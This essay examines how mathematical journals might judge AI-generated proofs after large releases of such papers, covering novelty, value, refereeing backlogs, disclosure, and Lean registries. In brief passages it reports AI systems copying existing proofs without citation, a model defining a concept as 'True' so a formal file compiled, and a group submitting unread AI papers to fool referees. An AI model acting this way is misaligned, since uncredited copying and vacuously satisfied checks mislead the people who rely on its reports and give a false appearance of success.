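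It isn't clear whether this selection makes AI-generated proofs look more or less readable than they are. Companies publicize their most spectacular theorems, which tend to have long and difficult proofs, so AI-generated proofs in general may be easier to follow than the Navier–Stokes paper, as First Proof's solutions were. But famous theorems also attract people willing to spend weeks explaining them. The Komlós conjecture soon had several expositions, and Lei and Ren explained the Navier–Stokes proof.

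Some of the less famous proofs also quickly reached mathematicians who could understand them. Two days after OpenAI's October release, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) by Proofs and Prompts published comments from mathematicians. One of them, Roman Sauer, recognized a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a space with a related object made of layers. Sauer could follow the proofs because he already knew the central idea and where it came from. A mathematician from another field would have found them much harder to follow.

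Not every paper that OpenAI released that week can attract someone like Sauer, let alone people like Lei and Ren. Journals mostly receive papers on problems that few people have heard of. For a paper like that, the author may be the only person with a reason to work out an explanation, and if the author can't, probably nobody will.

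## Whether AI-generated proofs are new and important enough

An author who can explain a little-known theorem still has to convince an editor that it was worth proving. Before anyone checks the proof, top journals ask an expert for a quick opinion on whether the result is new and important.

It is easy to produce a new theorem that no journal would publish. For example, the sum of the first n odd numbers, plus 17, is n² + 17. Quite possibly nobody has ever printed that theorem, and Lean would verify it in seconds.

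### Problems that come with their value attached

When someone solves a famous open problem, the editor hardly has to consider its importance, because other mathematicians established that years earlier. Some even offered money for a solution, as Paul Erdős did for many of his problems long before the Clay institute offered millions of dollars in prizes. The research organization Epoch AI keeps a set of open problems for testing AI systems and sorts them into tiers of significance on the advice of mathematicians, according to its *About FrontierMath* (2026).

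AI companies benefit from mathematicians' judgments about which problems matter whenever they announce a solution. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented each result as substantial progress on, or a solution to, a long-standing open problem. In comments that Proofs and Prompts collected that October, the mathematician Henry Wilton wrote of open problems, "The value they have is the value we have given them."

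Most papers can't borrow importance in this way, so their authors have to argue for it, usually in the introduction. They explain which earlier theorem the new one extends, which new examples it covers, and how someone working on a related question could use it. Making this argument requires a sense of what other people in the field want to know.

The name of a famous problem can mislead an editor about a proof's importance, which depends on the exact version solved. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof concerns a fluid with an outside force acting on it. The Clay institute's statement of the problem allows such a force if it is smooth. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls this version less interesting than the one without a force, and says mathematicians expected it to be much easier. Many of them mainly wanted to know whether a fluid can break down without an outside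 force.

A result can also become important after it appears. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points give four such pairs at the corners of a unit square, and five at the corners of two unit equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and in May 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated disproof. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems within a few days. That is better evidence of value than the problem's age, because it shows that other people could use ideas from the proof.

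### Solutions that were already in print

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to several of Erdős's unsolved problems. The model had found published papers that already solved them, which the website listing the problems had missed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recalls the backlash, and Weil deleted the post. Finding the papers was useful, but a journal editor would have had to reject the solutions if they had been submitted as new theorems.

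Unoriginal work is harder to notice when the theorem is new but the proof isn't. First Proof's organizers gave AI systems unpublished problems to rule out copied answers. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) reports that judges of the second batch found the systems did better when a problem resembled a published result. In several cases the systems translated an existing proof into the new setting almost line by line, kept its terminology and notation, and didn't cite it, which a human referee would have called plagiarism.

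Mathematicians often adapt one another's proofs, and it is acceptable for a paper to say that it follows an earlier method. This credits the earlier work and helps the referee judge how large the new step is. If an AI-generated proof omits the source, a routine adaptation looks like an original argument, and even the person who prompted the system may be fooled. The *Annals* makes authors responsible for the accuracy of their citations, but they can't check a citation that the system left out. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't reveal the omission either, because copied proofs also compile.

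### Searching for duplicates by machine

Ayrton Porto, who is based at a university in Argentina, tried in the summer of 2026 to automate the search for duplicates. Porto's program takes the source file of a paper, picks out the theorems, and asks a language model to translate each statement into Lean. It then puts each one through a series of tests:

1. It gives six of Lean's automatic tactics 10 to 30 seconds each. If any of them proves the theorem, the program calls it trivial.
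2. It looks for the theorem in Mathlib.
3. If Mathlib doesn't have it, the program searches two indexes of published mathematics, one with 9.2 million statements and one with 8.07 million, some of them from as far back as 1826. A language model decides whether each hit is the same theorem, a more general one, a special case or something else. The program ignores anything that appeared after the paper did.
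4. If Mathlib does have the theorem, the program compares the proofs by listing the lemmas that each one uses. For example, two proofs that √2 is not a fraction use 18 lemmas between them and share 5, so the program puts the distance between them at 1 − 5/18, or about 0.72. It counts anything above 0.5 as a different proof.

The old theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n², without the extra 17, was among the 24 theorems Porto used to test the first step. It passed as non-trivial because none of the six tactics can do induction. The program then correctly reported that Mathlib already contained it, but the search accepts whatever result comes back first, so it would have reported almost any theorem as known.

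Porto next examined real papers whose authors had withdrawn them because somebody else had already proved the result. Of 26 usable cases, Porto studied five closely and compared them with five ordinary papers. The language model produced Lean statements that compiled for seven of the ten. Porto checked these by hand and found that all four from withdrawn papers were faithful and all three from ordinary papers were not. One explanation is that Porto had chosen the language model because it did well on those same five withdrawn papers. So the experiment doesn't show how often the program would wrongly flag a new paper as a duplicate.

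In one failed translation, the language model defined "congruent number" in Lean as `True`, which makes every number congruent, and the file still compiled. A whole number is congruent only if it is the area of a right-angled triangle whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions, as 6 is for the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5.

Porto identifies further obstacles that a better program might not remove. Rediscovered theorems tend to be old, often from before preprints went online, a period the indexes cover badly. Mathlib usually keeps only one proof of each classical theorem, so Euclid's and Euler's very different proofs that there are infinitely many primes both became a call to the same library lemma. Nobody can rebuild Porto's test set either, because the main preprint server deletes a paper's source file when the author withdraws it.

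A tool like this could give a referee a useful list of old papers to look at. But it wouldn't have caught the copying in First Proof, because Porto ran it on the statements in real papers, not the proofs, and the copied proofs were of new theorems.

### 722 papers in one day

On Tuesday 6 October 2026, OpenAI put 722 papers in a public repository, claiming full or partial solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had tried. In *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Dent (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

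Every paper names only "OpenAI" as its author. Benjamin Friedman, writing on Proofs and Prompts, thinks the company did this deliberately to show off its product's creative powers. Wilton took it to imply that mathematics is no longer a human activity. The *Annals* and the London Mathematical Society both want human authors who can answer for a paper, so OpenAI would have had to find some before either could consider its results.

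OpenAI said in its announcement that it wanted the results to "push the frontier of human knowledge and enable further progress in mathematics." It promised to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes on the major results, and to improve the citations and exposition in future releases. It also said that it was working to release the model responsibly, and that it was therefore important to keep testing its unreleased models on mathematics. A week earlier, AGMAI, the group of mathematicians advising the company, had asked AI companies to stop testing unreleased models on advanced problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the group as calling the publication "the beginning, not the completion".

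The board of the French Mathematical Society replied two weeks later with *Communiqué Sur l'avenir de la recherche mathématique* (2026), which accuses OpenAI of disregarding the profession's standards of authorship, citation, exposition and ethics for the sake of promotion. The board refused to let mathematicians be reduced to registering and certifying sometimes botched proofs for private companies. It called the performance of language models truly astonishing. It also admitted that mathematicians had been racing to publish long before AI, and wanted them to decide together how to judge one another's work from now on. The board criticized OpenAI's conduct but didn't assess any of the theorems.

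Wilton's complaint bears more directly on value. He thinks that open problems give mathematicians structure, long-term goals and a yardstick for progress, and he compared the release to a tsunami. If he is right, a problem is useful while it is still open, and a solution that nobody learns from ends that usefulness and offers little in return. This is close to what happened when Thurston's work led other mathematicians to leave the field of foliations. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) disagrees in *The Mathocalypse*. The Association for Human Mathematics had written that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", and Aaronson imagined G. H. Hardy giving Ramanujan the same answer about his identities. He argues that anyone may try to solve an open problem, even a hated corporation, and that mathematicians who want to keep the problems for themselves are defending their careers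 rather than the public interest.

Both can be right, because a theorem can be valuable even if the way it was produced damages the field. An editor has to judge only the theorem and its proof, and specialists had to look at particular papers to do that.

### What specialists found in the papers

One of the most admired papers concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the primes are spaced. All the zeros that matter have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that the real part is always 1/2. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros in any part of that strip except a sliver that gets narrower higher up. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. There are about 10³⁸ primes up to 10⁴⁰. The new theorem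 implies that the standard estimate of that count is off by at most very roughly 10³⁵, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to about 10²⁰.

According to Proofs and Prompts, Tim Santens had thought such a theorem "complete science fiction". Leech and colleagues found little originality in the proof, however, because the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. They also found that four other papers in the release already relied on the theorem. It was a major result, but the ideas in its proof were apparently mostly old.

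Forty-five days later, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof also covers the related functions in OpenAI's theorem, so the theorem now follows from it in a line. A journal that received the paper in October might not have had a referee's report by then. An editor considering the paper today could judge only its method and whether that method is useful elsewhere.

The Unique Games conjecture, another of OpenAI's 372 problems, is about problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Suppose you want to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known fast method always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing more than that is as hard as a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe no fast method can solve. Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, had worked toward proving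 the conjecture for as long as they had known each other. She spent the evening of the release with the paper and told him it was so "horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help. It cited irrelevant work and relied on earlier results without explaining why known obstacles didn't apply.

But she also found a completely new and bizarre code in it, built by some recursive construction, and thought people had a lot to learn "from the aliens". She suspected that a more natural proof existed. Although these were first impressions sent by text message, she knows the problem as well as almost anyone, and her comments are the clearest testimony that an AI-generated proof in the release contained a new idea.

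Roman Sauer recognized his own favourite trick in two of the solutions but still called them deeply creative. Xiaolei Wu found that the list included almost all the major open problems in group theory. Wu noticed people in other fields claiming that the problems solved in their own fields weren't so important, a stage Wu had already passed. Such claims are hard to judge. Some were probably fair, but people are tempted to make them just after a machine has solved the problem they were working on.

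Another result is a slightly faster way to compute a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Since the 1960s, nobody had found a way to do this for n data points in fewer than about n log n steps. OpenAI's model replaced log n with log n raised to a power just below 1, something like 0.9999999999999. For a million data points, the formula saves a tiny fraction of one step. Aaronson still lists the result among the treasures of the release because many people had suspected that n log n was the limit.

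*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) is the only source in which people who already knew the problems counted the good and bad solutions. Its benchmark consists of open problems in algebraic combinatorics, which uses algebra to study counting and arrangement. OpenAI's public model GPT-6 Astra worked for two hours on each problem and solved none. In a collaboration that began in July 2026, OpenAI then tried its internal models and returned proposed solutions to 21 problems. The mathematicians accept 10 as genuine solutions to the problems they had posed, and say the texts were poorly written and took substantial work to understand. Only one of the 21 was in the October release, so the count isn't a success rate for the 722 papers. But it suggests that the person who posed a problem may reject a company's claim to have solved it.

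In *What the Machine Invented*, Ying Xie (2026) of Kennesaw State University examined 38 of the 372 families of results, in fields from number theory to mathematical physics, and tried to separate new lemmas and constructions from established tools and from new combinations of those tools. Xie calls the verdicts on novelty provisional and sometimes mixed. Specialists would have to confirm them, since one person can hardly be an expert in all those fields.

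*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* concludes that many of these papers, if correct, would be publishable in top journals. The number theorist Frank Calegari had been less generous about AI-generated mathematics in general. In August, in *OpenAI, updated* (2026) on the blog Persiflage, he wrote that people could generate a huge number of results that a reasonable journal, though not necessarily a good one, would have published if humans had written them. Both assessments may be right, since OpenAI chose famous problems in October and most prompts don't concern famous problems.

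Both are also predictions. Wilton pointed out that OpenAI doesn't submit its results to journals, which in his opinion makes it impossible for mathematicians to digest them. It also means no editor has to decide whether a badly written proof of a great theorem is worth repairing.

### Gowers's test and Sarnak's test

Gamburd quotes the test Timothy Gowers proposed in August, which is to prove theorems by methods that are "new and surprising but that with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". Neither Moshkovitz's "alien craziness" nor solving a famous problem is quite what Gowers was hoping for.

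Nobody can apply the second half of this test when a proof first appears, because it requires hindsight. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture seemed miraculous until Tao explained where the formulas came from, and then it seemed fairly natural. The Unique Games proof is surprising, but the only specialist who has described it so far expects the natural proof to be a different one. The Navier–Stokes proof has partial evidence in its favour, since Lei and Ren discarded much of the construction but kept two of its ideas. An editor can't wait for hindsight, but can at least ask the referee whether the central idea would make sense to someone who hadn't seen the problem.

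The number theorist Peter Sarnak proposed a more radical test in a lecture in Bangalore in January 2025, and again in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in August 2026. A system would receive a conjecture in its original form, with no outside data or theory, and would have to determine whether it is true. Sarnak named the test after AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

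Sarnak's example is a conjecture that Ramanujan made in 1916. Multiplying out the infinite product x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴… gives a series that begins x − 24x² + 252x³ − 1472x⁴ + 4830x⁵. Ramanujan guessed that for every prime p, the number in front of xᵖ is never larger in size than 2p^(11/2). When p is 2, the number is −24 and the limit is about 90. When p is 5, the number is 4830 and the limit is almost 14,000. A schoolchild can check such cases, but Pierre Deligne did not prove the conjecture until the 1970s. The proof came out of his work on the Weil conjectures and depends on a large body of geometry that is not apparent from the statement.

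Sarnak expects a system without that theory to fail, as it would on most theorems whose proofs need abstract concepts. He thinks AI systems will instead extend theories that people have already built, as the chess program Stockfish extended human chess theory. He says that if he is wrong, mathematicians would have to rethink what mathematics is, because they would know that important statements are true without understanding why.

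By Sarnak's standard, Gamburd places the Navier–Stokes proof with Stockfish, since the agents started from everything people had published, including a human programme for this problem. That seems right, and the same applies to every system built on a language model. These systems were all trained on existing mathematics, including Deligne's work, so none of them can be tested by that standard. For the same reason, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute Sarnak's prediction. But the proof has already brought about the situation he warned of, even though no machine started from zero.

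Sarnak's test is for AI systems, so an editor can't use it to judge a paper, but it shows what most of the praise for the October papers leaves out. Specialists admired solved problems, clever combinations and one strange code. Their first reactions didn't describe a new theory, meaning a set of concepts that makes a whole range of questions easier. People often value such a theory above the solution of any single problem.

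### Crediting only what AI tools can't do

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Qi Guo (2026) of Renmin University of China proposes a way of judging papers that would favor new concepts. Mathematicians would subtract every part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did that part by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept, the organization of a theory, or the willingness to take responsibility for the whole. Guo would apply the same baseline to every paper because nobody can reliably tell from the prose whether an author used AI.

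This appeals to a referee with too many submissions, because a paper that any graduate student could get from a chatbot in an afternoon adds little for readers who have the same chatbot. Guo's list also gives credit for definitions, examples and simplifications, which people have tended to undervalue compared with solved problems.

The objection is that Guo's rule measures the author's contribution and not the value of the result. Journal readers want to know what a theorem says and what they can learn from its proof, and neither changes when a new model comes out that could have found it. Under Guo's rule, a paper's merit would shrink every few months. The rule also has an odd consequence for work by unreleased models. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the combinatorics problems and OpenAI's internal models solved ten, so standard tools couldn't reproduce those ten solutions, at least at first.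 The rule would therefore subtract nothing from their merit, even though no person found them and there is hardly anyone to credit.

Guo partly anticipates this by limiting the rule to judging a paper "as a human research contribution". Judging a paper that way makes sense for a hiring committee, but even a committee may not get a clear answer. Discussing the Riemann hypothesis in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), Calegari says he doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill with AI systems and how much from access to better models and more computing power. He expects some of today's squabbles over recognition to soon seem strange.

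A journal has less reason to ask how much a human contributed to the discovery. Suppose somebody rewrites the Unique Games proof so that a graduate student can follow the new code and use it on another problem. Guo would credit the rewriting, because a single prompt to a machine involves almost no human contribution to finding the proof. An editor who rejected the paper for that reason would also be rejecting the theorem and the idea in its proof.

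## Whether refereeing can keep up, and the new routes proposed

Refereeing OpenAI's 722 AI-generated papers would take 7,220 hours at ten hours each, about what a referee spends on a typical paper. That is about four years of full-time work for one person, and referees are volunteers with other jobs. Tao predicted such a backlog in August, when he wrote about proof abundance. By October some editors had stopped accepting papers.

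### Six journals and a three-week pause

*ESAIM: Probability and Statistics* closed to new submissions from 19 October to 8 November 2026. In a notice on the site of its publisher, EDP Sciences, the journal blamed a substantial increase in submissions across the field, which it attributed largely to AI. Five other journals took part in the pause: the *Electronic Journal of Probability*, *Electronic Communications in Probability*, *Stochastic Processes and their Applications*, *Bernoulli*, and the probability series of the *Annales de l'Institut Henri Poincaré*. At *ESAIM*, authors could still send revisions, and referees continued to review the papers they already had.

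Acting together made sense because authors who find one journal closed will usually try another. The first two of those five are also more exposed than most because, according to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, they charge authors nothing and share a volunteer editorial board.

The journals were probably not all in equal trouble. The Bernoulli Society (2026) told its members in a November bulletin that *Bernoulli* had paused "in solidarity" with three of the others, to give their editors time to think about AI. *Bernoulli* then revised its aims and scope and adopted an AI policy for authors, reviewers and editors. The board of *ESAIM* planned to review the same things and look for practical ways to manage the volume of submissions. Neither announcement gives submission figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the increase was.

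A three-week pause doesn't reduce the number of papers, since authors can hold on to them and submit when the journal reopens. *Notes on Number Theory and Discrete Mathematics* had already tried a longer pause, explaining in *NNTDM suspends new submissions from 1 December 2025 to 1 February 2026* (2025) that submissions had outgrown what its volunteers could handle. A pause mainly gives editors time to write new rules, so its effect depends on those rules.

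Changing a journal's scope may help more than an AI policy. For example, a journal could announce that it no longer considers routine extensions of known theorems, and its editors could apply that rule without finding out who or what wrote the paper. A month before the pause, Amit Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, made a similar request in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026). Harlev urged these institutions to decide which kinds of mathematics they want to encourage, announce their choice and reward that work, without waiting for everyone else to agree. Harlev thought small journals could move first.

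### Two papers a month

Many mathematicians post their papers on arXiv, a free online server, before a journal accepts them. Its volunteer moderators check that a paper is of scholarly interest, but they don't referee it. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month, in any subject.

Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI. People used to be able to write papers only so fast, and moderators stepped in when somebody far exceeded that pace. Nobody knows any longer how fast an author can write. Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. ArXiv also received almost 9,000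 support tickets in that last month.

闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, adds that a rejected paper still uses up one of the two places, because moderators have spent time on it. ArXiv had complained of thin papers and of "salami" papers, which split one piece of research into several. Submissions to its artificial intelligence category had grown more than sixfold in two years, while total submissions had about doubled. The growth in mathematics may therefore be quite different from the headline figure.

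ArXiv had begun with a narrower rule. The CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension. The evidence must be beyond dispute, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction in the generated text to fill in the real numbers. The October limit also applies to authors who check everything.

*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv received 42,152 papers in the limit's first month, another record. That is about 4% more than in September. One month can't show how many papers would have arrived without the limit, but there are reasons to expect a modest effect. Few mathematicians write 24 papers a year. The limit also applies only to whoever submits the paper, and telescoper (2026), who blogs about astronomy, expects large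 collaborations to get round it by taking turns. One person would need thirty years to submit OpenAI's 722 papers under the limit, but 361 employees could submit them in a month.

An author who understands neither of the two papers can still post both.

### Disclosing AI use

William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, helped select papers for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference. Kretschmer reports in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) that the conference received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers Kretschmer had to review, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. Six of those were so obviously bad that Kretschmer didn't need to send them to other reviewers. The rest were harder to spot. Experts gave one of them good scores after reading its polished first few pages, and didn't notice that the later proofs had no substance.

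SODA reviewers are only required to read the first ten pages, so they are easier to fool than journal referees. A journal referee who looked for the hard step would have reached the empty pages.

Another submission came from a group that admitted never having read it. Language models had written all of it as a test of whether it would get past the referees, and the group planned to train its system on the referees' reports.

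Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to make authors disclose their use of AI in detail. Kretschmer's essay begins with such a disclosure, which names the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists its tasks, such as finding legal precedents and helping with the bibliography. The *Annals* already asks authors to specify where AI contributed, and the London Mathematical Society lets its journals ask for more detail when they need it.

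SODA had a disclosure rule too, but Kretschmer calls it so vague that it was effectively useless. Offenders rarely faced discipline, and only a few honest authors wrote enough to help a reviewer. This weakens the case for disclosure, since the rule failed against the people who caused the trouble. Kretschmer proposes a more precise rule. An editor could then reject a paper for a false declaration alone, without first finding the mistake in the proof.

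However, The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) cites studies in which admitting to AI use lowered readers' trust in the work, and warns that there is no common standard for what to disclose. These studies suggest that the doctoral student who hid a language model's contribution to a thesis was right to see disclosure as a risk.

An earlier article on the same publishing blog, The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026), argues for requiring less disclosure. Authors would be responsible for everything they submit, but would give details of AI use only where it affected the analysis or the method, not where it helped with brainstorming or prose. That division suits laboratory science better than mathematics, where a chatbot's suggestion of the lemma that makes a proof work could count as both brainstorming and method.

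Disclosure of AI use shows a referee which pages to read first and helps others decide who deserves credit, but it doesn't establish that a proof is correct, new or comprehensible.

### Software that screens submissions

Tao can imagine a software filter that would screen papers before any referee sees them, much as many journals already check for plagiarism. It would look for inadequate verification, missing attributions and incoherent explanations, so it would address correctness, value and comprehensibility, but only by catching failures.

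Such a filter could well have caught the SODA paper with the empty proofs, because a program can process the fortieth page as easily as the first. But authors can run a similar program before they submit, and have an AI system revise the paper until it triggers no warnings. The experimenters at SODA planned to use human referees in much the same way. Goodhart's law applies here too, since a filter becomes less reliable once people write papers to satisfy it.

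Some journals would also have to reconsider their own rules before screening papers with AI. The London Mathematical Society, for example, does not let its referees do this, so an editor there would need to explain why the journal should be allowed to. Software that runs on the journal's own computers would at least keep manuscripts private.

### Palomar, a registry for Lean proofs

A proof in Lean doesn't need a referee to confirm each step, but somebody still has to organize the other checks, such as compiling the files and comparing the formal statement with the informal one. Lean developer Kim Morrison launched a registry called Palomar for this purpose in August 2026, according to the history on Lean's website. In *Palomar*, a post on the blog What's new, Tao explained that people who aren't Lean experts have trouble making these checks.

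The submission template on Reservoir, an index of Lean projects, makes that job as small as possible. The author supplies the two files that comparator needs, and a reader has to inspect only the short one that states the theorem. Comparator and independent kernels check the rest. Another file describes the result in words and records its authors, how much of the work was automatic, how faithful the statement is, and who has reviewed it.

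One project prepared for Palomar, also on Reservoir, proves a result about functions of several complex variables. OpenAI's Codex agents wrote the Lean code and audited it under a user's direction. The project's description claims no outside human review of the mathematics or the code. This disclosure is useful, and it shows how little human attention a project can have received by the time its author is ready to submit it.

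Palomar covers correctness and replicability, in the sense that the check can be rerun, but leaves value and comprehensibility to others. It still needs a mathematician only to judge statement fidelity, meaning whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. *VibeRegistry / slopnet* (GasStationManager, 2026), posted on the Lean users' forum in February, had proposed a similar registry in which experts would sign off on each theorem's statement after software had checked the proof. That registry started with two entries. An expert might need only a few minutes to sign off on a short statement about whole numbers, but would need far longer for the classification of finite simple groups, which has 5,600 lines of definitions.

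A registry lists projects but doesn't maintain them. Lean Pool, an AI-maintained archive, accepts only finished projects and keeps them working as Lean changes. It gives priority to projects that Palomar has already accepted, and it provides search and documentation.

### ProofForum and Mathematical Discourse

Marco Trombetti, a mathematician at the University of Naples, built a website for AI-generated proofs that people still have to read. Trombetti (2026) says in *ProofForum* that building it took about a month, with help from friends and colleagues. Someone posts a proof, and other mathematicians point out gaps, suggest repairs, or mention that the theorem is already known. They can also simplify the argument or explain its main idea, and eventually certify that it seems correct. Trombetti compares the site to GitHub, where programmers share and revise one another's code.

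A journal usually asks one referee for a verdict on the whole paper, and the report stays private. On ProofForum, somebody who has checked only the third lemma can say so, and the next reader can start with the fourth. Several people can thus share the work of replicating a proof by hand. Comments about earlier results and simpler arguments would also help readers judge the proof's novelty and would gradually make it more comprehensible. So ProofForum could, in principle, help with every test a referee applies.

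It has little track record. By September Trombetti had posted, without checking every detail, some AI-generated papers that claim to solve problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of open questions about groups. Trombetti calls this part of the experiment, and says that finding an error or an earlier proof would also be useful. Failed attempts are worth recording too, since that could stop other people from paying to have a machine repeat them.

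The precedent isn't encouraging, however, since no expert had been willing to vouch for many of the AI-generated proofs on the Erdős problems website. Trombetti proposes giving credit for what he calls *humanization*. He argues that a mathematician who turns fifty pages of machine output into five clear ones has made an intellectual contribution, and that the site should record it separately from finding the proof and verifying it. Readers would then have a reason to volunteer, provided that the people who hire mathematicians also value this credit.

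*Mathematical Discourse*, the peer-reviewed video journal on Tao's list of new projects, publishes research talks. It isn't specifically for AI-generated proofs, but it could provide what the other proposals lack, a named person explaining the argument to experts. A referee can also watch an hour-long talk in about an hour.

Companies known as paper mills already sell fake research to scientists who need publications. In *A new type of paper mill*, Eric Dolores-Cuenca (2026), a researcher at Yonsei University in Seoul, warns that one could sell authorship of correct mathematics. An AI system would pick out important questions, other systems would solve a small share of them, and Lean would filter the answers. A buyer could rewrite the paper to defeat any AI detector, and would be unlikely to disclose where it came from. Some of the experts Dolores-Cuenca consulted thought the scheme plausible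 within a few years, and they couldn't think of a way for journals to detect it.

A talk might expose such a buyer, but Dolores-Cuenca warns that a bad talk proves little. The speaker may be nervous, inexperienced or working in a second language. A good recording isn't conclusive either, because anyone can read a script, and viewers can't interrupt a video. Referees would learn more by sending the speaker a few questions and asking for answers on camera the same day.

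One reader of Dolores-Cuenca's post proposed that every future contribution consist of a proof with a Lean certificate and a YouTube video. That would address correctness and some of comprehensibility, but nobody would have to judge whether the theorem was valuable. Referees at a video journal would at least make that judgment.

### Should these proofs have venues of their own?

Another reader of the same post made the boldest case for separate venues, proposing that journals publish very few articles, each for a broad audience, and that everything else go into repositories. Universities would judge young researchers by talking to them and reviewing their work instead of counting papers. The reader argued that nobody can reliably predict which results will turn out to be useful, so it is better to keep them all and wait.

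The practical argument for a registry is strong. A Lean proof in a registry takes up no referee time, and anyone who needs the theorem can use it immediately. If the same proofs were sent to referees, they would delay papers by people who had understood their own arguments. AGMAI similarly advised companies to put proofs that nobody understands into an independent repository.

But a repository can fill up with theorems that nobody digests. Trombetti asks how graduate students will learn group theory if the newest arguments exist mainly as enormous formal proofs, since students learn mathematics by reading proofs. He adds that the most valuable part of a paper is sometimes an argument on page twelve that somebody later uses in another field. Someone who only looks up the theorem will never see that argument.

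Defenders can reply that journals don't guarantee that mathematicians will digest a proof either, because many published papers have few readers after the referee. A public file also lets people start working on a proof immediately, as Rubinstein did with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

But few theorems are that famous. An obscure result may get an explanation only if its author writes one, and an author who gets nearly as much credit for a registry entry as for a paper will stop at the entry. Separate venues therefore do the least harm when committees treat an entry as evidence that a theorem is true and give most of the credit to whoever explains it.

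The other objection is that separate venues would create a lower class of mathematics. Some of the names already suggest one. GasStationManager invited people to call the proposed registry "slopnet", and Lean Pool's *lean-pool* places the archive between Mathlib and a repository called "merely-true". If mathematicians assume that anything involving AI belongs in such places, authors will have one more reason to hide their use of it.

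Whether a separate venue harms the standing of its proofs depends on how it selects them. ProofForum accepts proofs because a machine produced them, so a good argument could carry that label long after people had mastered it. Palomar accepts proofs because Lean has checked them, which doesn't reflect badly on the author, and it can publish human proofs beside AI-generated ones. Where a proof appears also doesn't determine how much the theorem matters, since the only complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a Lean file. A separate venue would do less damage if a mathematician who turned a registered proof into a clear paper could submit that paper to a journal.

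Journals aren't ready for papers that explain existing AI-generated proofs, because editors want new results and a theorem that has spent a year in a registry is no longer new. Lei and Ren's two-part account of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would probably not qualify, since it claims no original mathematics, although it has done more than the original paper to make the argument readable. Unless editors start to count a first comprehensible proof as a new result, mathematicians who write these papers will have to publish them elsewhere.
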